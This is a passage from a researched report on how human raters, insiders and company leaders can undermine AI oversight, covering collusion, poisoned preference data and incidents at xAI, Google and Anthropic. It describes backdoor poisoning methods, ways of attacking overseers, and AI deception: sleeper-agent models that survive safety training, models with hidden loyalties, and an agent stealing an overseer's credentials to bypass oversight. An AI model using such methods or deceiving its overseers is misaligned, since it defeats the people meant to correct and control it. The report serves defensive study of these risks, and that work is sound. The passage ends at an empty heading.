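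Even if the chatbot judges well, the company has overpaid, since it could have bought the chatbot's opinion directly for much less. Its raters are also no longer independent, and the benefit of asking several people depends on that independence.

### Why independence matters in a vote

A company can ask several raters the same question and keep the majority's answer. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply contains a factual error. Honest raters are right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

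$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2+\binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2+0.8^5 \approx 0.94.$$

If one member always gives the wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right for the majority to be right. If two do, all three honest members must be right.

| Panel of five | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest | 94% |
| Four honest, one answering at random | 90% |
| Four honest, one always wrong | 82% |
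| Three honest, two answering at random | 82% |
| Three honest, two always wrong | 51% |

A single saboteur therefore does as much damage as two people who toss coins. The table slightly overstates the danger, because it assumes that saboteurs are always wrong, which would require them to know every right answer. If saboteurs judge as well as honest raters and then report the opposite, one cuts the panel's accuracy to 85 per cent and two cut it to 65 per cent.

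Adding raters solves the problem of random answers but can make sabotage more damaging. If two-fifths of a pool toss coins, the right answer still gets 68 per cent of the votes on average, so a large enough panel will nearly always choose it. That share falls to 48 per cent if the same two-fifths always give the wrong answer. With 15 raters, six of them saboteurs, the majority is right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the panel of five. Adding raters makes the majority less accurate once saboteurs make up more than 37.5 per cent of the pool.

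Raters who use the same chatbot have a subtler effect. Suppose the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and gives everyone the same answer. If three of the five raters follow it, their majority decides every verdict, so the panel is also right 90 per cent of the time. Each of the three is more accurate than before, but the panel is less accurate than one with five honest raters. If all five follow the chatbot, they agree on every question. An honest panel is unanimous only about a third of the time, so the company may think this less accurate panel is its best.

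### Finding cheats by comparison

When only a few raters cheat and they act separately, other raters' answers can expose them. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) had eight Mechanical Turk workers label each of several thousand Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. In trials, 79.8 per cent of labels matched the majority's choice. The figure fell to 74.6 per cent in the first full batch and 71.0 per cent in the second.

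The cause was a few prolific workers who labelled posts without reading them. They had met the entry requirements of at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98 per cent approval rate. Clients are often reluctant to reject work, so a careless worker can build up a good record. Rizoiu and colleagues compared each worker's labels with the majority of the others, flagged those who matched less than 25 per cent of the time, and had other people relabel their posts. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87 and 91 per cent.

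The threshold caught only crude cheating. Someone picking one of three labels at random would match the majority about a third of the time and pass. For later batches the team accepted only workers who had matched at least half the time, which would exclude most random guessers. But "neither" was the right label for 78 per cent of the posts in the final dataset, so a worker who always chose it would have matched the majority about that often and looked reliable. A test set with equal numbers of each label would expose such a worker.

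Other datasets contain prolific cheats. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) examined four datasets and found that two included workers who answered many two-option questions but were right only about half the time. Workers who answered more tasks tended to be less accurate in these two datasets, but there was almost no such pattern in the others. Pay per task may explain the pattern in the first two, since a person who doesn't read the questions can finish far more of them in an hour.

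Ueda and colleagues compared ways to limit the influence of these workers. One established method, the Dawid–Skene model, alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each worker's reliability, and gives reliable workers more weight. With five labels per question, it raised accuracy over a simple majority vote from 84.5 to 89.9 per cent on one affected dataset and from 89.4 to 92.9 per cent on the other. With only two labels per question, it did slightly worse than a simple vote on the first dataset. Giving less weight to the most prolific workers raised accuracy in that case from 76.9 to 80.9 per cent.

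All these methods treat disagreement as a sign of poor work, so they can penalise good raters. The one person on a panel who recognises a sarcastic post, or a subtle mistake in a proof, will disagree with everyone else. If raters know that the company judges them by whether they agree with the majority, they have a reason to guess what others will say instead of reporting what they think.

### Paying raters to agree

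Paying raters to agree makes this worse, because it rewards collusion. A company that has no known answers to check ratings against might pay two raters a bonus whenever their answers match. Honest raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time will match on 68 per cent of yes-or-no questions, either because both are right ($0.8^2$) or because both are wrong ($0.2^2$). If they collude by answering "yes" to everything, they match every time and earn every bonus without doing the work.

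Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that try to remove this temptation. They also compare each rater's answers with those of others, but aim to make honesty the best choice for a rater who expects the others to be honest. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the shares of "yes" answers that two raters give on other tasks, which they do not have in common. For a shared task, each receives

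$$\text{bonus} = M - y_1y_2-(1-y_1)(1-y_2),$$

where $M$ is 1 if their answers match and 0 if they do not. The company can multiply this by any sum of money. If two raters say "yes" to everything, $M$ is 1 but the expected agreement is also 1, so they earn nothing.

Suppose "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. The average bonuses are then:

| What both raters do | Bonus for matching alone | Bonus under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule |
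|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Toss coins | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always answer "yes" | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the same chatbot, which says "yes" half the time | 1 | 0.50 |

The rule defeats the simple collusion it was designed for, but raters who follow the same chatbot earn nearly three times as much as honest ones, even if they don't know each other. Any shared shortcut whose answer varies from question to question, such as always preferring the longer response, has the same effect. Liu and Chen's proof does not cover this case, because in their model a rater's only information about a task is an independent and imperfect impression of the right answer.

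Even within the model, random guessing and systematic lying can be stable outcomes too. If everyone else guesses at random, a careful rater's answers match theirs no more often than chance, so nobody has a reason to start being careful. If everyone judges carefully and then reports the opposite, they match as often as honest raters do and earn the same. Liu and Chen show that no other stable outcome pays raters more than honest effort does, which gives raters a reason to prefer it, but they still have to expect one another to choose it.

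Peer prediction also becomes expensive when faults are rare. If only 1 per cent of replies contain an error, two honest raters would still match 68 per cent of the time, but they would match about 67.3 per cent of the time by chance alone. Their average bonus falls from 0.18 to about 0.007, so the company would have to multiply it by 25 to reward their effort equally. Paying reviewers for correct final answers becomes expensive for much the same reason.

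### Why detection needs some known answers

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate raters' accuracy from agreement alone. If all raters are equally accurate, do better than chance and make independent mistakes, and if they match with probability $m$, their accuracy is

$$p=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sqrt{2m-1}}{2}.$$

For a match rate of 68 per cent, the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 80 per cent. But if the raters collude and match every time, it gives an accuracy of 100 per cent, even if their answers have nothing to do with the questions.

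*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (Dong, Li and Wang, 2021) concludes that collusion is impossible to detect without some correct labels. A company that sees only the labels cannot tell whether its raters agree because they are all correct or because they have coordinated their answers. The paper therefore proposes a costly "oracle", which could be a trusted expert or a set of questions with known answers. The proposed system learns when the oracle is worth its cost, and closely monitors the labels for sudden changes, which may mean that a group has started to collude.

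The experiments suggest that occasional access to an oracle makes the system much more robust. But the workers in these tests followed strategies the researchers programmed, and real colluders might change their behaviour gradually to avoid attention.

A company can expose a group of raters who ignore the questions by including a modest number of items whose answers it already knows. With 20 yes-or-no items and a pass mark of 14, a rater who is right 80 per cent of the time has about a 9 per cent chance of failing, while one whose answers are unrelated to the questions has about a 6 per cent chance of passing. Colluders may defeat the test by sharing lists of the items they recognise, so the company needs to keep replacing those items. The test won't catch raters who share a good chatbot unless it includes questions the chatbot gets wrong.

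Evidence other than the labels can also help detect cheating. In the keystroke study, participants who had probably used AI or outside help were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant. They may have been using the same proxy server to hide their locations, or one person may have been running several accounts. But people who share a home or an office may also share a location, so a match is a reason to investigate raters but not to dismiss them automatically.

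There is little public evidence that people who rate AI models organise to collude. Ueda and colleagues cite earlier research on online workers who shared their answers, but they had to add artificial colluders to their datasets to test their methods. Widespread use of the same chatbot seems a more likely cause of matching answers, because raters don't have to organise it.

### Sabotage and poisoned preference data

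Some raters want to make the model worse. One contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and sometimes chose at random without paying attention. The contractor doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

For common questions, the contractor is probably right. Suppose one label in a hundred comes from a rater who always picks the worse answer. If the true scores of two answers differ by 2, the reward model still learns a gap of about 1.92.

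Specialised rating work is more vulnerable to sabotage. If only five people are qualified to rate answers on a topic, one saboteur supplies a fifth of the labels, which can be enough to reverse a close comparison. Companies that hire small groups of experts get better judgement but depend more on each person's honesty.

Security researchers call deliberate tampering with training data "poisoning". They worry most about backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

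Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how much preference data a malicious rater would have to corrupt to plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. When they poisoned 0.5 per cent of the data, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers with the trigger fell from 75 to 44 per cent. But the backdoor did not reliably carry over to the language model trained with that reward model unless they poisoned about 5 per cent. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, those shares would be 500 and 5,000 corrupted labels.

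The reward model was therefore much easier to corrupt than the finished chatbot. This is reassuring about a lone rater in a large workforce, but less so about a group or someone who can alter other people's labels. The experiments used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and one form of RLHF, so the 5 per cent figure may not hold for other systems. Some companies train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, which removes the stage where the attack tended to fail.

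*PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested how about twenty models respond to poisoned preference data. The effect of the poisoning grew with the share of poisoned data, and larger models were not inherently more resistant. Backdoors also sometimes responded to triggers that had not appeared in the poisoned data, so a company that finds and blocks one trigger may not have removed the backdoor.

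The number of poisoned ratings may also matter more than their percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the text from which models first learn language. About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the documents were not preference data. But if the same pattern held for ratings, a larger workforce would offer less protection than the percentages suggest.

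Researchers did all of this poisoning in laboratories, where they knew exactly which data they had changed. The reports about commercial work contain good evidence that contributors submitted spam to Scale and that OpenAI's contractors used AI against the rules, along with one anonymous person's account of sabotage. Neither Landymore nor Cox identifies a released model that behaved differently as a result.

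The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because outsiders seldom see the preference data behind a commercial model and a backdoor could stay hidden until somebody used the trigger. A company that records who supplied each label can investigate more easily, since it can discard a dishonest rater's work, retrain the reward model and see what changes. Mercor told Cox that it removes people from its projects if they use AI, but its published reply does not cover the ratings they have already submitted.

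## Employees and contractors who misuse trusted access

A rater who lies spoils only the labels they submit, but many people who build and check AI models have access they could use to do other kinds of harm. A red-teamer may be able to use a model that the public cannot, an engineer can open the designs of the computers that train the model, and someone on the product team can rewrite its instructions. Insider risk is security specialists' term for the danger that such people will misuse their access, knowingly or not.

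In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as someone who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could cause harm. Trust here means access to whatever the organisation values, such as its data, buildings or reputation. Martin and Mercer compare insiders by whether they act deliberately, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they first became inclined to do harm, and how much access they have. Most of these features help to distinguish five types of insider.

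| Type | How the harm comes about | What the person lacks as an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Breaks a rule or falls for a trick without meaning harm | Knowledge, or control over their own conduct |
| Coerced | Obeys a threat | Control over their own conduct |
| Bribed | Serves an outsider in return for payment | Fitting intentions |
| Planted | Took the job in order to do harm | Fitting intentions, from the first day |
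| Self-directed | Follows a plan of their own, for money, revenge or a cause | Fitting intentions, often lost after joining |

Most known insiders turned against their employer after joining, so a background check at hiring misses them. Fewer were planted, but known insiders are mostly those who got caught, and a well-prepared plant may be harder to catch than an angry employee. Martin and Mercer think insiders are most dangerous when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. They also admit that there is little evidence for many practices in personnel security, the usual defence.

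Companies and their critics can disagree about who counts as an insider threat. An employee who gives documents to a journalist betrays the company's trust but may serve the public. The researchers OpenAI dismissed over alleged leaks are a disputed example.

### How oversight becomes a target

An attacker who wants an AI system to misbehave can target the system or the people who are supposed to stop it. Ditz and colleagues use threat modelling to study attacks on those people. They draw oversight as if it were a computer program, with data flowing between users, the AI, the overseers, the overseers' software, management and an outside advisory board, and mark each point where someone with more authority meets someone with less. The overseers are an attractive target because, unlike ordinary users, they can see inside the AI system and intervene in it.

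To find the threats, Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE, a standard checklist named after the initials of six kinds of attack.

| Threat | What an attacker might do | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: using a false identity | Trick an overseer into revealing a password, then log in as that person | The attacker's decisions look like the overseer's |
| Tampering: changing data or behaviour | Poison the AI's training data, or hide instructions in its input | The overseer misunderstands how the AI works |
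| Repudiation: doing something forbidden without leaving a trace | Bribe or threaten an overseer who can edit the logs | Nobody can establish who did what |
| Information disclosure: reading secret data | Intercept what passes between the AI and the overseer | The attacker learns how the oversight works |
| Denial of service: blocking access | Flood the overseers' software with requests | Overseers cannot see a problem or cannot stop it |
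| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra rights | Trick the AI out of its safeguards and exploit software flaws | The AI can overrule the overseer |

Ditz and colleagues warn that an AI agent could also steal an overseer's credentials and act in that person's name, bypassing oversight completely.

Bribery and coercion can produce the same act, such as approving a dangerous output and deleting the record. Ditz and colleagues separate them because a threat targets a person's self-control, while a bribe targets their intentions. The difference affects which defences work. A threatened reviewer still wants to do the job properly and may use a confidential way to ask for help, if the company offers one, but a bribed reviewer will avoid it. Logs that reviewers cannot edit help in both cases, at least by letting an investigator reconstruct what happened.

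Requiring a second approval also helps, because the attacker must corrupt two people. If one reviewer in 100 would take a bribe and the company picks pairs at random, both members would take it in about one pair in 10,000. But the protection largely disappears if corrupt reviewers can choose who countersigns, or if the second person approves without reading.

The threat model lists things that could go wrong but includes no estimate of how often they do. The best available evidence on how often they happen is a handful of incidents at AI companies. Not all the people involved were overseers, but each had access that the company's checks failed to control.

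### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Anyone who can edit this prompt can change how the model behaves without retraining it, even after others have tested and approved it.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

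After another change on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours, even when people had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic.

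xAI did have a check for such changes. According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, the company acknowledged that the edit had somehow skipped its normal code review. The February incident had already shown that one employee could alter the prompt alone, so the weakness had survived for nearly three months after xAI learned of it. In both cases the public noticed the result.

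Gonzales reported in eWeek that after the May incident, xAI promised stricter code review, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction if the published version is the one Grok uses, but it does not reveal changes made by training. Code review does not help when the company itself approves a bad instruction. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI later reversed changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot gave racist responses.

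xAI's own statement is almost the only evidence about who was responsible in May. It suggests that an employee acted alone, which may be true. The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. When a company investigates itself and names nobody, outsiders cannot tell whether an employee broke the rules or followed an unwritten order.

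### The engineer who copied Google's designs

The case of Linwei Ding is much better documented because it went to trial. Google hired him as an engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the data centres' chips and systems, although Google later described him as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

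Google had many standard security controls. The US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), lists guards, cameras, door badges and two-factor logins. Google restricted its most sensitive files to people who needed them for their work. It also logged certain data transfers, compared login locations with badge records, and limited network access for employees who travelled to China.

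Prosecutors said Ding evaded the monitoring of transfers by copying text from confidential files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 files this way. That averages about one and a half a day, which probably made the uploads harder to notice than a single large transfer.

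By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which offered him about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. In 2023 he founded his own company in Shanghai, and he did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

Google's monitoring caught Ding once, after he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. An investigator questioned him within a week. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the 500 earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

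Google's logs contained evidence of his earlier activity, but according to the indictment the company searched his network history only after it learned, on 29 December, that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. By then he had resigned, and 19 months had passed since the first upload. A signed promise is a poor substitute for searching the logs, because it relies on the honesty of the person under suspicion.

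Another employee helped to hide Ding's absence. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), security camera footage showed the colleague scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this favour. The colleague may not have known about the theft, and a person can defeat a security control without meaning to harm the company.

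In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presents him as having stolen on behalf of China's government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit that government.

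Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, though each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

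In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The indictment describes how Google locked his laptop and traced his uploads, but not whether Google changed its controls afterwards.

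The surviving evidence suggests that Ding acted on his own initiative and turned against Google about three years after joining, rather than arriving as a planted agent. His job was not to find faults in models, and the secrets concerned computing infrastructure, but his case matters for oversight because people who evaluate unreleased models also need access to valuable secrets. If a feeble and disorganised theft could go unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, a careful one might go unnoticed for longer.

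### Mythos Preview and the contractors

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The company offered it to Microsoft, Apple, Google and about 40 other selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems.

A small group of outsiders was using the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. The group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where people look for information about unreleased models.

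*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a Slashdot post quoting Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group that accessed the new model had been hired as a contractor to help evaluate Anthropic's models, and so already had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The group guessed the new model's online location from the format of earlier addresses, which had leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI.

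The group's source said the group had built simple websites with the model and avoided questions about cybersecurity to try to escape detection. The source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The company had no indication that the activity had spread further, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

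Anthropic's later account seems to describe the same incident, although some details differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises a risk report that the company published in August. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a handful of people working for its data-labelling suppliers had used a security flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They had then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

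The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable through it for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody reached customer data or took the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy elsewhere.

No check limited which models each contractor could open, so a person with permission to evaluate some models could reach another by finding its address or obtaining a key. Anthropic acted quickly once it knew, but its own monitoring had not alerted it.

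David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing access in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ people does so is

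$$1-0.999^{n}.$$

That is about 4 per cent for 40 people and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. Lindner went further, saying that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence. The leak in this incident also came through a contractor, not through one of the companies on the list.

A second failure on the same contractor platforms lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors used these platforms to rate and attack Anthropic's models, but the automatic filters that should stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run there. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests.

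Anthropic left outside vendors to screen these people, and said many of the vendors could not have stopped even relatively unsophisticated attackers. It concluded that before April 2026, someone who wanted to misuse the models could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, which would have put a planted insider in an overseer's role.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

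This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but staff read only a small part of the red-teaming work, where a planted insider would have the best excuse for asking about weapons. Anthropic had planned for dangerous users and dangerous models, but it conceded that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It had overlooked the risk from the people it paid to make its models safe, which Ditz and colleagues had warned about the year before.

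In all of these incidents, the company learned of the problem very late or from something other than its routine monitoring. These incidents may make internal controls look worse than they are, because a company that catches an insider on the first day has little reason to tell anyone.

### Sabotage of safety tests

Leaks, theft, unauthorised use and altered instructions have all occurred, as has at least one case of sabotage during training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products.

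No case of an overseer deliberately sabotaging a safety test is publicly known, but doing so would not require much skill. A tester could leave out the most effective attacks, use a weaker version of the model, or secretly add the test questions to the training data so that the model learns to answer them well. The company would then receive a good result and a plausible record of how the tester obtained it.

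Accidents show how easily sabotage could pass unnoticed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report included a review by one of its own Claude models, which noted that some test material had leaked into training data because a mechanism for excluding it had repeatedly failed. Nobody suggests this was deliberate, but a saboteur who leaked test material on purpose could blame the same faulty mechanism. The filters on the contractor platforms were off for 11 months through an oversight, and an insider who turned them off deliberately might have gone unnoticed for as long.

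The obvious protection is to have several people look for the same faults. Suppose three red-teamers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a particular fault. The chance that at least one reports it is 87.5 per cent. If one of them conceals everything, the chance falls to 75 per cent, a drop the company can survive. If only one person understands the subject, and that person is the saboteur, the chance is zero. Finding biological and cyber risks takes rare expertise, so the most dangerous faults may have the fewest people looking for them.

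### Leaders as insiders

The leaders of an AI company have more access than anyone who works for them. Ditz and colleagues place management above the overseers in their diagram and list management's access to the oversight system as one of three entry points. But none of the attacks they describe under the six headings starts with management.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that AI models could have hidden loyalties. A company's leaders could have a model trained to behave normally in tests while secretly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. If governments, armed forces and businesses then adopted the model, that person or group would have agents inside all of them. The model might also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on.

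The argument depends heavily on how many people have to take part. A coup has traditionally needed soldiers and officials willing to obey, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. Training a large model has also needed many engineers. As AI systems do more of both kinds of work, a leader needs fewer people, and any one person's refusal matters less.

Hidden loyalties remain hypothetical, since nobody has publicly identified a released model that has one. The technical evidence concerns simpler backdoors, such as the "sleeper agents" that Martin and Mercer cite. Researchers trained these models to start behaving differently on a certain date, and the deception survived later safety training. A model with a hidden loyalty would be harder to train than one that only has to recognise a trigger, because it would have to work out for itself when an action would help its master and hide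 this aim the rest of the time. This would also give testers more behaviour in which to find a mistake.

There is some evidence that testers can find a model's hidden objective. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described an experiment in which they gave a model such an objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The result is encouraging for audits in general, but less so for an audit of a company's leaders, because the leaders usually decide what the auditors may see.

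Sceptics can also object that too many employees would notice a plot to corrupt a flagship model. The cases above weaken this objection but don't refute it. Google missed Ding's copying for 19 months and Anthropic overlooked its missing filters for 11, but in each case nobody was looking for the problem. A plot to corrupt a flagship model would have to go unnoticed by people who examine that model every day. The public noticed the changes to Grok within hours in May, though those changes were crude and made the chatbot behave absurdly.

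Leaders may not need secrecy, because they can openly set a model's instructions, choose its customers and keep its strongest version for themselves. Davidson and colleagues treat open loyalty to a leader as a separate danger, and it requires no technical breakthrough. Hidden loyalty is useful mainly when a leader wants to control models that other people believe are working for them.

They recommend audits for hidden loyalties, strong internal security and rules that forbid AI systems to help anyone seize power. Anthropic has since adopted such a rule. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave, which includes refusing to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic itself asks. This could obstruct a leader who gives the model an improper order, but not one who can quietly retrain it without the rule.

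To prevent that, more than one person would have to approve changes to training, including those requested by the chief executive, and the logs would have to be protected from editing by leaders. The same two-person check protects against a bribed reviewer, but it works against a leader only if the second person can refuse without losing their job.

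## Pressure on staff who approve releases or object to them

The people who can stop an AI model's release usually work for the company that wants to release it. Both the approvers and the testers who report problems to them have superiors, launch dates to meet and often shares in the company. Even without bribes or threats, a faulty model can be released because an approver finds the evidence against release slightly too weak, or because a tester decides that an objection isn't worth the trouble.

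### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, oversees them.

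Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it. The company's May 2026 governance framework requires a written justification for accepting any remaining risk and rules out deployment if that risk is too high. But whether a model has reached a danger threshold is partly "a holistic judgment".

This flexibility can favour caution. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But flexibility also makes it easier for a leader who is eager to launch to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

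The board committee was less independent until September 2024, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. That November, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

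Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards, and ask for criticism from inside and outside the company. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the decision. Jared Kaplan took on the second role in 2024. Both men are co-founders, so the two people who must approve have very similar interests.

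The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Its examples are internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads. The framework gives no one outside Google a veto.

| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
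| OpenAI | Safety staff, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board or its safety committee |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and plan its safeguards | Internal councils | Google's own management |

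Governments can also slow a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The administration was worried about security, so a request like this may do little to help a tester who objects for another reason, such as a model flattering its users.

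### What approvers gain from a release

Many people at AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, which rise in value if the company's models sell. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no stake at that time. The Foundation's board oversees releases, but the Foundation also gains from them because its grants depend largely on the value of its shares.

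OpenAI's agreement with Delaware is meant to address this by requiring directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The rule governs directors' motives, which, like those of any overseer, are hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic relies more on limiting its overseers' financial stake in the company. Its filing to go public in October 2026 describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold company shares. The trustees can therefore choose directors without considering their own wealth. They do not approve models, so their influence on a particular release depends on directors willing to overrule Amodei and Kaplan.

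A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. The pledge means each founder has less to gain personally from a high share price, but one who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want it. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it.

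Google's staff hold shares in its parent, Alphabet, which also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing. A single AI model therefore matters less to the value of their shares than it would at a company that sells little besides AI, though it may matter just as much to their careers.

Owning shares gives approvers a reason to avoid disasters, but only to the extent that those disasters would hurt the company. Suppose a company is worth \$1 trillion and releasing a model on time would add 2 per cent to its value. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance the model causes a disaster that halves the company's value and costs everyone else \$5 trillion. Shareholders can expect a net gain of about \$15 billion, while the rest of the world can expect to lose \$50 billion. An approver with \$10 million in shares can expect to gain about \$150,000 by approving the release.

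### One release and one refusal

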